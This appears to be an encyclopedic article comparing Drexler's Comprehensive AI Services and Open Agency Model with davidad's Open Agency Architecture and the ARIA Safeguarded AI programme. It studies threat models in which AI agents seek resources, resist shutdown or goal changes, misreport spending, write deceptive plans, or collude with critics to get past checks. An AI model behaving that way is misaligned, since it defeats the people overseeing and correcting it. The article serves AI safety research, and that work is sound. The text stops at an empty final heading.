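# Open agency proposals: Drexler's Open Agency Model and davidad's Open Agency Architecture

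## From AI services to open agencies

An open agency is an arrangement in which separate, inspectable AI components propose plans, judge them, carry them out and monitor the results under human direction. The engineer Eric Drexler and the researcher David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", each proposed such a design for AI that could become far more capable than people. Both designs come from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm. They rest on the premise that very capable AI can do large, long-running work without a single system setting the goals, making the plans and acting on them.

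The premise could fail if components that each have only a short, limited task can together pursue a long-term aim that nobody chose. Everitt and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility before either proposal, noting in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that a system of AI tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every part is a specialised tool.

### The unitary agent

Open agencies are an alternative to the unitary agent, a single AI system that holds goals, makes plans and acts on them. Agency comes in degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) treats goal-directedness as one of the three pillars of agency and defines it as a preference for some outcomes over others, such as a chess program's preference for winning.

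Much of the worry about unitary agents rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An agent whose goal extends into the indefinite future is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and controls more resources. An agent that plans well therefore has a reason to gather resources and to resist anyone who would switch it off or change its goal, almost whatever the goal is. Around 1990, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the example of chess, where the narrow aim of playing the best possible game could justify turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

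The thesis covers a wide range of goals, but not all of them, because Bostrom's formulation assumes that the agent's final goals concern the future. Drexler (2019) built much of his case on that condition in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A translation program, for example, has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Greater intelligence would improve the translation, but it would not give the program any use for computing power next year.

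### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Its basic unit is the AI service, a system that performs a specified task with limited time and resources. This definition depends mainly on its bounds on scope, time and resources. The task calls for a particular result, such as a translation or a bridge design, and effects elsewhere do not count. The task also ends, so the system gains nothing from what happens afterwards. The amount of computation, information or money the system may use is fixed in advance.

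None of this limits what a service knows. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described a translator as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. It would translate a chemistry book better if it knew chemistry, and better still if it understood human motives, but it would still be a function from text to text. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) similarly argues that software becomes more like an agent as its goals spread across more domains and longer periods, not as its knowledge grows.

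Drexler also expected optimisation to tighten the bounds. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its builders have removed everything that does not make it faster. Similarly, if developers penalise an AI system for computing time and side effects, training will tend to remove planning that does not serve the task. This argument depends on developers including those penalties. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also argued in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that the worrying systems are those that keep learning or planning after training, for instance by using an external memory, and that it is less clear whether pressure during training restrains them.

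Drexler argues that a collection of limited services could do everything a general intelligence could, because creating a service is itself a task that services can perform. When a client wants something that no existing service provides, development services can interpret the request, suggest an implementation, build and test it, and monitor the result in use. They may train a new model or combine old ones. The collection can then expand to meet any demand, and "comprehensive" describes this breadth, as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

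If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of such tasks. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself, because the services that build AI components would improve by using better components.

From this Drexler concluded that nobody needs a general agent. Such an agent would need all the same functions, including the ability to develop new ones, inside a single opaque system. With separate services, people can test each part alone, compare rival proposals and send them to independent critics. Drexler still thought someone would probably build a general agent unless others actively prevented it and, as Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) points out, he hoped that highly capable services would help protect the world from it.

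*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives an example of CAIS in which one service supplies a model of the world, another plans and a third decides. Together, these services perform roughly the functions of a unitary agent, which raises the question of why the collection is not also an agent.

Drexler replied with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, it chooses as though it gave each outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*), its utility, and took the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*). A single service can easily meet those conditions, because a system that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices. But the theorem applies to one agent and does not provide a shared *u* for a group, and there is no standard way to merge the members' utilities.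 Services with opposed jobs, such as designing and finding faults, may have no consistent shared aim.

This establishes that a system of services can avoid acting as a single maximiser, but not that it will, and Drexler did not claim otherwise. He observed that the global economy already accumulates resources and improves technology without a central will, and he expected similar system-wide tendencies, which he called tropisms, among AI services. He argued that designers could readily avoid collusion among components, but warned that services might together develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and wrote that the conditions for avoiding it needed further study.

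### One factory, two designs

Suppose a company wants to design and build a battery factory. It could hand the whole project to a unitary agent, which would choose a site, design the plant, order equipment, hire contractors and revise the plan when a supplier failed. The agent would hold the same goal for years, and the convergent steps would all make success more likely. These include securing a larger budget, gaining wider access to the company's accounts and getting some protection against replacement by another system halfway through. Nobody would have to program these aims, since they follow from planning well towards a distant result.

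With AI services the work looks different. Drexler's own example was engineering design, and it extends naturally to a factory:

- A conversational service turns the managers' words and sketches into an informal description of the plant.
- Another service converts the description into technical specifications, and goes back to the managers when their requirements conflict.
- Design services generate candidate layouts, simulate them and score them against cost, safety and output.
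- Screening services compare the survivors with competing designs, and the managers choose one.

Procurement, scheduling and inspection would follow the same pattern, each being a task with its own budget and end date. The managers would keep the long-term aim of having a working factory. No component would have the job of improving itself or of bringing about some preferred state of the world.

The contrast is least clear for planning. A planning service might finish within an hour and still produce a plan that runs for five years. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why a bounded planner told to cure cancer could not return a plan that involved deceiving the people who might stop it. Shah granted that the dangerous subgoals could reappear "one level up", in the plan instead of the planner. He thought they would be easier to notice and fix there, but he offered only tentative reasons.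 Wei Dai was particularly concerned that a developer in a hurry might remove the human review and feed the plans straight to machines. Much of the factory's safety therefore comes from managers reading the plan before anyone acts on it, and a time limit on the planner cannot replace that review.

### Richard Ngo's comments

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* in January 2019, after discussing CAIS with Drexler over several months. He agreed that AI services would probably take over most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

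Ngo argued in part that many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep updating an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how to split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. He accepted that an AGI might be modular inside, but doubted that people could specify the modules, or even understand them, and still compete with systems that learn their own internal structure. Shah made a similar prediction based on the history of deep learning, where systems trained end to end had overtaken hand-structured ones in vision and language.

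Ngo's other objection, which bears more directly on the opening question, is that something has to combine the services. In the factory, an overseer would decide which service to call, with what budget, and what to do when the results disappoint. That job requires broad knowledge and long episodes, since the overseer has to follow a complex plan through. A goal-directed overseer could use every bounded service beneath it for its own purposes. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, in which case the dispute is about how well a divided overseer competes. Commercial pressure could also produce a goal-directed overseer. A chief executive who cannot improve on the AI's advice only adds delay, and a company that removes the executive may leave the AI in charge, with an instruction to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this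 was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Ngo and Drexler were closer on research priorities than the objections suggest. According to Ngo, Drexler thought safety researchers should study which combinations of architectures, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour. Ngo still thought, with less confidence, that technical work on unbounded agents was more useful, because it is easier to reduce a large risk than a small one. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes four and a half. But he valued CAIS most as a research agenda, and wanted more work on whether systems of modular, bounded parts are safer or more dangerous than the alternatives.

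### What large language models changed

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He had imagined that specialised systems would provide specialised services. Within a few years a single general model could translate, write code, draft a plan and criticise it.

Critics count this against CAIS. They argue that AI could have developed into a market of modular services, but a few laboratories built a few very large models instead. Copies of one model share everything they learned in training and, apart from the effect of their prompts, have much the same dispositions, so few internal differences would divide them if they ever worked towards a harmful end. A fault in the base model could also spread to every product built on it. Defenders of CAIS reply that a general system is not necessarily a unified one. A model that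 answers a question and stops is performing a bounded task, however many subjects it covers, and copies serving different customers are not working on a common project.

When Drexler returned to the report in 2023, he wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing every function into one system would add needless complexity. He accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that a language model could act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour. But he kept his main claim. Developers still fit general models to particular jobs through prompts and further training, and still assemble working systems from several models and other software. In his view, general ability makes specialisation easier.

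Events since then support both sides. Drexler had expected little practical demand for general agents, yet Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, reports that many in Silicon Valley called 2025 "the year of the agent". Bryan discusses an AI that is given $100,000 and told to set up a web store and earn $1,000,000, with no evident limit on how it does so. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI, 99% of whom were exploring or developing agents. But researchers still propose assembling systems from parts. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a small orchestrating model, in the same position as Ngo's overseer, that directs separate experts in fields such as logistics and contract law.

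The critics seem right that Drexler misjudged how developers would build AI. Their point changes what counts as a part, though it leaves open whether bounded parts are enough. In 2019 the parts were separate systems. They are now better described as roles, such as designing or checking, which are distinct from the model that fills them. One model could lay out the battery factory in one session and look for errors in the layout in another. Only the instructions, information, memory and permissions of each session then separate the designer from the checker, and a blind spot in the shared model may affect both. Drexler answers that developers can vary the models through training and prompting, and can withhold lasting memory and communication between them. Someone has to choose these measures and keep to them, even though doing so is often less convenient.

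In December 2022 davidad proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which separates world-modelling, planning and real-time action and requires a mathematical proof before deployment. In February 2023 Drexler proposed the Open Agency Model, which assigns AI models to roles such as proposer, critic and executor and leaves the important decisions to people.

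## Drexler's Open Agency Model

Drexler designed the model for large tasks that need many skills over a long period. *The Open Agency Model* gives the examples of building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug. Drexler accepts unitary agents for narrower jobs that one person can do alone and that call for fast decisions, such as driving a car or playing a board game. For the larger tasks, he thinks that merging planning, management, execution and auditing into one opaque process would have major disadvantages, and that any gain in simplicity would be an illusion.

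Drexler took the basic pattern from generative models, such as language models and image generators. These turn a prompt and a random number into an output. A different random number gives a different output, and users throw most of them away. Someone planning a trip, for example, might ask for several itineraries, pick one and have software make the reservations. He claims that this pattern scales up.

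### Developing a drug

Drexler describes the stages in enough detail to apply them to the drug example, though he does not work through it himself. Suppose a company wants a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs.

The managers begin with a prompt that states the goal, the budget and the deadline. It may also include a rough sketch of an approach or examples from earlier drug programmes. At this point the goal is text that the managers can rewrite whenever they like.

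Several generative models then write plans. One plan might be to modify a known molecule, another to develop an antibody, and a third to test a drug that doctors already prescribe for something else. A company with only one suitable model can vary the prompt and the random seed, though the plans may then overlook the same things. Each plan lists concrete steps, with costs, milestones and reasons. Only the written plans go on to the next stage, not the internal computation that produced them.

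Critics, which are separate from the proposers, compare the plans. One might predict whether each compound would harm the liver, while another checks whether the proposed trials include enough patients. A poor explanation is reason enough to reject a plan. The managers receive a shortlist with the critics' objections attached, and either choose a plan or ask for more. The company discards most of what the models wrote.

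The chosen plan becomes a set of assignments for specialised agents. One arranges the chemical synthesis, another runs the toxicity tests, and a third later finds hospitals for the trial. Each receives instructions, a budget and a deadline, and returns its results. Monitoring systems compare spending, milestones and regulatory compliance with the plan and report to the managers. If the compound damages animals' livers, the managers can cancel the remaining steps, send the test results to the proposers and ask for a new plan. Because the agents work in small steps, the company learns about the problem before it has paid for a clinical trial.

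Drexler stresses that these stages are roles, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. In an online discussion, he responded to the objection that splitting up a powerful AI either destroys its intelligence or leaves one part intelligent enough to raise the whole safety problem again. He answered that his case for safety assumes no limit on intelligence, and relies instead on how hard it would be for the parts to collude.

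### Four safety problems

Drexler argues that this structure changes four standard problems in AI safety. One is corrigibility, which means accepting correction. Instrumental convergence gives a unitary agent a reason to resist any change to its goal, but a planning model receives its goal in a prompt. If the managers decide to treat a different disease, they write a new prompt and the model produces a new plan, with no earlier goal to defend. This works only if the model has no goals of its own and is not acting out an agent that has them.

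Interpretability means understanding what a system is doing and why. A unitary agent can keep its plan inside its own computation, where people may be unable to read it. An open agency has to write the plan down because a different system will carry it out. The laboratory agent, for instance, needs to know which compound to make. This guarantees that the agents can interpret the steps, but Drexler says only that people may be able to interpret them too, "with caveats".

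Drexler addresses power seeking by giving agents bounded tasks. An agent that runs toxicity tests, for example, finishes when it delivers the results, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal may plan in secret to gain power. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the agency as a whole might still push for larger budgets.

The remaining problem is alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. People may have only one chance to set the goals of an agent that becomes dominant, because it could then block any change to them. In an open agency, people direct many systems continuously and can correct a mistake after an early step. Drexler assumes that the parts will usually do roughly what people want but will sometimes fail. A dangerous plan has to get past the critics, the managers and the monitors, and the protection they provide depends heavily on how different these checks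 are from one another. If each of the three misses one dangerous plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same plans, one in ten gets through.

### Role architectures and agency architectures

A month later, *Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023) explained how language models could fill these roles despite their faults. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently misbehaved in a persona called Sydney, and users had found prompts that made ChatGPT ignore its rules. Drexler blamed much of this on the job the chatbots were doing. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types. Developers have a much easier problem with a model that only reviews trial designs, because it receives a narrow range of inputs and can take few actions.

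He also proposed making tasks episodic, so that each one starts from the same fixed model with no memory of the others. A critic judging the tenth compound would have no memory of its verdicts on the first nine, so it could not pursue a scheme across the series. Writing a long-term plan can itself be a short, episodic task. Some jobs, such as building a library of engineering designs, need lasting memory. For these, Drexler wants records that people can audit, though he concedes that making them readable may make the system somewhat less capable.

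In *Role Architectures*, Drexler also wrote that "choice is a human function", which AI supports with evaluations and explanations. He addressed the question of why anyone would divide the work when one model could do everything. He replied that such a model makes the work easy to divide, since a new role may need only a new prompt and the model can help design the roles.

In January 2025, Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reduced the stages to proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing plans, and called the result the "AI Agency Architecture". It also stated outright that guaranteeing the good behaviour of a superintelligent AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, a conclusion that *Role Architectures* had drawn only conditionally. The guarantee is unnecessary because developers do not have to package intelligence as a single entity, and insufficient because careless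 or malicious people could still build something dangerous, so the world also needs lasting defences against such systems.

Drexler also strengthened his claim about corrigibility. He argued that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so correction is part of the design. The drug plan, for example, would include a decision point after the animal tests. This makes changing the plan routine, but it does not show that a model with its own preferences would cooperate with developers who wanted to retrain it.

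Drexler's latest statement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, draws together 27 articles from two years. It was online by mid-January 2026 and cites *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, which Drexler sent to subscribers on 21 November 2025. He compares agency architectures to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon without a unified agent controlling the whole project. He also repeats his 2019 argument that optimising a bounded task keeps its use of resources low. That argument still depends on the assignment treating resources as a cost. An agent told to find as many active compounds as possible would have a use for a larger budget, unlike one told to test 500 compounds as cheaply as it can.

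### What people can express by choosing

People keep control of an open agency largely by choosing between plans, so it matters how much information a choice can convey. A commenter on Drexler's proposal measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. With ten plans, a realistic number, that is about 3.3 bits. Even if people could read four billion plans, or about 2³², their choice would convey only 32 bits. A one-kilobyte plan, about a page of short notes, contains roughly 8,000 bits, so almost everything in it would come from the model.

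The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead. A model writes two plans, a person says which is better, and the model uses the answer to write the next two. After four billion plans, the person has made two billion comparisons and conveyed up to two billion bits.

The arithmetic is correct, but people contribute more information than their final choice. The managers also describe what they want in the prompt, which can be long, and whenever they revise the plan. Language models have learned a good deal about human preferences from their training data, and Drexler suggests using that knowledge to evaluate plans. Rejecting a dangerous plan takes only one bit, provided the managers recognise the danger.

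The objection does show that a large pool of proposals cannot be the main source of good plans. Suppose plan quality follows a bell curve and the managers judge it perfectly. On average, the best of ten plans will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Reading a hundred times as many plans only about doubles the gain. Feedback makes better use of the same reading time, but it also pushes the model towards whatever its readers find appealing. Drexler warned in *Role Architectures* that this kind of selection can do harm. It is probably best to improve drafts through feedback and then give them to critics that had no part in the feedback.

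### Speed, cost and competition

Another commenter doubted that an open agency could act quickly enough to stop a hostile AI, or cheaply enough to be worth using. A third person replied that consulting many models would need perhaps 10 to 20 times the computing hardware, but that companies accountable for the results would pay this to avoid a ruinous failure. The same person thought the system could run in real time, because Drexler's diagram has arrows that reach evaluation and implementation without passing through people. But this saves time by letting AI make choices that *Role Architectures* gives to people, so a company has to pick between machine speed and human judgement for each decision.

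Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour speed. The argument uses Amdahl's law. If human review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading system that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed this way. Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

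Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent than AI that only supplies information and leaves every action to people, because agents can choose what data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to compute. This is less of a problem for Drexler's model, because an open agency contains agents that act, and its planning models can also use search and experiments.

The argument about speed applies to open agencies, but the pressure to remove people depends on the task and grows as the AI improves. If a drug programme takes six years and the managers spend two weeks of it choosing and revising plans, removing them would save less than 1% of the time. If AI cut the rest of the work to eight weeks, those two weeks would be a fifth of the total, and the company would have a much stronger reason to automate them.

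Competition seems less likely to push companies to merge the other roles. Drexler points out that extra checks require computer time rather than salaried staff, so a company could keep its proposers, critics and monitors but let a model choose the plan. Its organisation chart would look almost the same, but people would no longer make the decision that the design reserves for them.

Drexler wants people to prepare for hostile AI in advance rather than rely on fast reactions. They would use bounded systems for engineering, strategic planning and simulated attacks, so that strong defences are already in place when a dangerous agent appears. He admits in the original proposal that this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

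According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, laboratories are trying to make AI more agentic because users ask for it and it makes business sense. Drexler describes the trend differently in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" products mostly organise work on particular tasks. Both descriptions can be true of the same product. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, treats his work as an account of what people could build, and notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway.

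### Budgets and visible plans for a unitary agent

One commenter on the proposal accused Drexler of comparing open agencies with a straw man, since developers could also give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline and require it to publish its plan. Another asked what the model adds to the ordinary practice of giving an organisation AI tools.

Drexler concedes much of the second point. He wrote in *Role Architectures* that people have always divided large projects into roles like these, and in 2025 that the idea was so general it should hardly need a name. One commenter compared it to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, with its fixed duties and written records. Drexler adds the claim that the arrangement will still work when the AI in every role is far more capable than the people in charge. Human organisations provide only limited support for this claim, because their managers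 and staff have broadly similar abilities.

Unitary agents and open agencies differ in who enforces the budget. Suppose a unitary agent runs the whole drug programme with a limit of $50 million. It writes the plan, spends the money and reports on the spending. If its goal is to get the drug approved, the limit is an obstacle, and the agent has both a reason and an opportunity to misreport its spending. In an open agency, the system that buys the chemicals cannot change the plan, and another system checks the accounts. If the company added an outside auditor to the unitary agent, let managers choose among rival plans and gave the work to other systems, it would have built an open agency, with the original agent as one of the proposers.

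The commenter also argued that publishing a plan is not enough in either design, because the plan may be deceptive, and that developers should examine the model's internal activity while it writes the plan. Drexler considers this examination less important. He would even accept unreadable messages among the models that draft and test a proposal, because the finished plan must specify concrete actions and critics can insist on clear explanations.

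That answer is good when the steps themselves reveal the harm. If the drug plan orders far more computing power than its simulations need, a critic can object without knowing why the planner asked for it. The answer is weaker when every step looks ordinary and only the planner could foresee the result. A more capable planner could find such plans more easily, and Drexler allows planners of any ability. He would rely on equally capable critics to catch these plans, which works only if the critics do not collude with the planner.

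## Davidad's Open Agency Architecture and the programme that followed

In Drexler's model, people choose between plans with the help of AI critics. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad asked for a mathematical proof as well. He wanted an AI system that would "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating catastrophic risks worse than the present ones. The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that does irreversible damage and nobody has a reliable defence. He meant the system as a stopgap to prevent catastrophe while researchers worked out how to build AI that people could trust permanently.

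Davidad cited MuZero as a precedent for separating world-modelling, planning and real-time action. MuZero is a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. He noted that it could probably still beat GPT-4, a far more general system, at Go. But nobody can interpret MuZero's model, and davidad's plan depends on a model that people understand.

### Stopping a pandemic

Suppose a group of governments wants to use this design to prevent engineered pandemics. They first need a world-model, an explicit description of how the relevant part of the world behaves, including how pathogens spread and how quickly hospitals fill up. AI modellers draft it from scientific data. People review each change, much as programmers review code, and a record shows who approved it and where experts disagree. Some of the modellers look for sequences of events that the model allows but an expert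 would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes in the model.

Other AI services, which davidad calls elicitors, help each government express its wishes in the formal language of the model. Some search for futures that meet every written requirement but that people would still hate. The result is a specification, a formal statement of what the system must achieve or avoid.

Planning happens inside the world-model. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, produces candidate policies. A policy is a rule, here a neural network, that maps the system's observations to its actions. During training, a simulator exposes each policy to the worst outcomes that the world-model permits. A model checker then tries to prove that the policy satisfies the specification in every case the world-model allows.

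The governments have different priorities, so the training produces several policies. A bargaining program calculates how much each policy is worth to each government. It selects a policy such that any alternative that is better for one government would be worse for another. The governments then read reports on this policy and on what would probably happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it.

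Once deployed, this top-level policy makes broad decisions and delegates the details. It might decide that a city needs more testing, then set the goals for narrow policies that run the testing equipment. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, suggests a time limit of about a minute for a narrow policy and a week for the top-level one. Davidad's original proposal allowed the top-level policy some number of decades.

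This departs sharply from Drexler's division of roles, in which the managers keep the long-term aim. Davidad's governments approve a policy that may then pursue their aims for decades, and Kolly and Segerie write that it "can function almost like an AGI". Davidad accepts the kind of long-lived overseer that worried Ngo, and tries to constrain it in advance. People could delete the top-level policy and start again, but Kolly and Segerie recommend this for malfunctions rather than for a policy with bad aims, against which the proof is the main protection.

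### Four assumptions

Davidad listed four assumptions behind the plan. He thought that if any of them failed, people would find out before deployment, which would make the project "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The scientific sufficiency hypothesis is that people can build a world-model accurate enough for the job and still understand all of it. Kolly and Segerie explain that the model would have to cover every scale from quantum chemistry upwards, with a separate theory for each, because no computer could simulate even a single room molecule by molecule. They report that davidad expected building the model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer of their post found that estimate very implausible, and also doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe in this way.

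The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that a limited set of prohibitions can keep humanity safe without a full theory of human values. Davidad's analogy is that keeping the volume below 80 decibels protects your hearing even if you don't understand music. He hoped to write most of the prohibitions as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the boundary of a person's body. These would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the body. Kolly and Segerie worry that prohibitions good enough for a few weeks might not be good enough for decades.

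The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that a computer can prove the necessary facts about a large neural network in a reasonable time. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but researchers had verified policies that act over many steps only in simple environments.

Davidad wanted to speed up the checker with highly capable AI that nobody needs to trust. A method called branch and bound makes this possible. Suppose the checker has to prove that the chance of a disaster stays below 1% for every combination of infection rate and vaccine supply. It starts by calculating an upper bound on that chance across the whole range. If the bound is 3%, the checker splits the range in two and repeats the calculation for each half, because smaller ranges usually give tighter bounds. It finishes when the bound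 for every piece is below 1%.

An AI can do the difficult part, which is deciding where to split. If it chooses badly or tries to sabotage the proof, the checker may take much longer or never finish. But the checker still calculates every limit itself, so it will not approve a piece above 1%. People have to trust the short program that does the calculation, but not the AI that guides it.

The fourth assumption, which davidad called the time-bounded optimization thesis, is that developers can train a policy to finish its work and stop. One method is to make the reward negative after a deadline, so that a policy scores worse if it keeps running. Kolly and Segerie call this a shutdown timer, not a shutdown button, because people cannot use it to stop the policy early. Davidad was confident about this assumption, but a limit of several decades protects much less than a limit of one minute because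 it gives the policy time to benefit from gaining extra resources and influence.

### Credal sets

Scientists disagree about how the world works, and often have no reliable way to put probabilities on the competing theories. Davidad therefore represents the world with a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any weighted average of distributions in the set is also in the set. A policy passes only if it satisfies the specification under every distribution in the set.

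Suppose the governments are considering two policies for distributing a new vaccine, and the specification requires the probability of serious harm to stay below 1%. Three world-models make different predictions. Scientists think the first is probably right and the third very unlikely, so they give the models weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Weighted average | Worst case |
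|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.148% | 4% |
| B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.611% | 0.8% |

Policy A's average chance of causing harm is (0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.09 × 0.2%) + (0.01 × 4%) = 0.148%, about a quarter of policy B's. The worst-case test admits B but rejects A, because one of the models gives A a 4% chance of causing harm. The credal set also contains every mixture of the three models, but the checker does not have to test the mixtures, because the chance of harm under a mixture is an average of the three models' figures and cannot be larger than the largest of them.

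Whether B is the better choice depends on how much the governments trust the weights. If the first and third models are the only candidates, A's average stays below 1% until the third has a weight of about 0.23. Governments with good evidence for a weight of 0.01 would be giving up a safer policy by choosing B. The worst-case test makes more sense when the weights are guesses, or when a powerful planner is searching for policies, because a planner that only has to keep the average low can choose a policy that is disastrous in an unlikely case.

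Adding models to the set can raise the worst-case chance of harm but never lower it. If a fourth model gave B a 1.5% chance of harm, neither policy would pass, so a very broad set might rule out every useful policy. But a narrow set might leave out the truth. If B actually causes harm 10% of the time, through a mechanism missing from every model, the proof is still mathematically valid but gives no protection. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that credal sets help with known unknowns but not with possibilities nobody has considered.

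### Objections and replies

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had told Drexler that one part of a divided AI might still be intelligent enough to raise the whole alignment problem. Davidad agreed that the planner in his design would be that intelligent. He answered that the specification sets the planner's goal and the checker tests what the planner produces. Because the checker works on the entire neural network, including the parts that people cannot interpret, it could rule out harmful behaviour whatever the cause, but only relative to the specification and the world-model.

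Davidad also conceded that his plan would avoid the problem of building an AI that humanity could happily defer to forever. He proposed the plan as a compromise because he did not expect anyone to solve that problem before AGI arrived. A commenter replied that the central problem was instead how to build a system that gains understanding people lack without killing them, and suspected that davidad had moved this problem into the modelling stage. Davidad answered that modelling would mostly organise existing science. He expected to need superhuman ingenuity for engineering, which belongs to the planning stage and has to pass the checker.

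Soares raised another difficulty when he summarised part of the plan. His example was a policy that provably puts two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and has no other large effect. He noted that anything capable of finding such a policy is also "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". If an error in the world-model makes a harmful policy look safe, a powerful search may well find that policy.

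Davidad hopes that at least one model in the credal set will expose the trick, so that the policy fails the worst-case test. He also guessed that established science contains few errors that an AI could exploit. Soares thought that much of the plan depended on finding sets broad enough to expose tricks and narrow enough to allow useful policies, and that a toy example should be possible. Davidad agreed and said that making one was on his list. One of the explanation's two authors wrote, about two years after publishing it, that the lack of prototypes was the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

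According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview with an introduction by an AI model, davidad had by 2026 also proposed specifying problems so tightly, with as many as fifty tie-breaking rules, that each has only one correct answer. The AI then cannot hide anything in its choice between acceptable answers. This does not help when an error in the world-model makes the one correct answer harmful.

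Another, older objection is that proving something about a model does not prove it about the world. Davidad once made this criticism of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's work on provably beneficial AI. He later came to agree with Russell that good enough models were plausible, though he thought they would probably need credal sets. The history of bridge building gives some support to this view. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is limited, however, because a powerful planner, unlike a bridge, in effect searches for errors in its engineers' calculations.

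### Safeguarded AI

The bridge figures come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by davidad and sixteen others, including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It generalises the core of davidad's design into a framework with a world-model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world-model. The world-model must cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

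The guarantee can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as more computing power is used. This standard is looser than davidad's original one, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone still cannot meet it. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

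In 2024 davidad began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He stopped using the name "Open Agency Architecture", though he still considered the programme an example of an open agency architecture. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that requires verification first.

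Davidad cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded a team to develop specialised AI. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he said he had done so because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that he would have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs. Davidad's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

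By May 2026 Nora Ammann had replaced davidad as programme director, and he had become technical adviser. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann dropped the gatekeeper goal because timely international agreement on it had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. A gatekeeper offers little protection from people who can run a dangerous model without one. These reasons are political and commercial, and don't settle whether a gatekeeper would work technically.

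Ammann keeps the small trusted checker and leaves the search for proofs to AI. She also wants systems to compare their observations with their world-model while they run, and to alert people when the two disagree. This would partly address the gap between the model and the world, if the disagreement appears before the harm. She lists as an open question how much AI can help with this work if it is not reliable and well aligned.

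### Proofs for 123 software libraries

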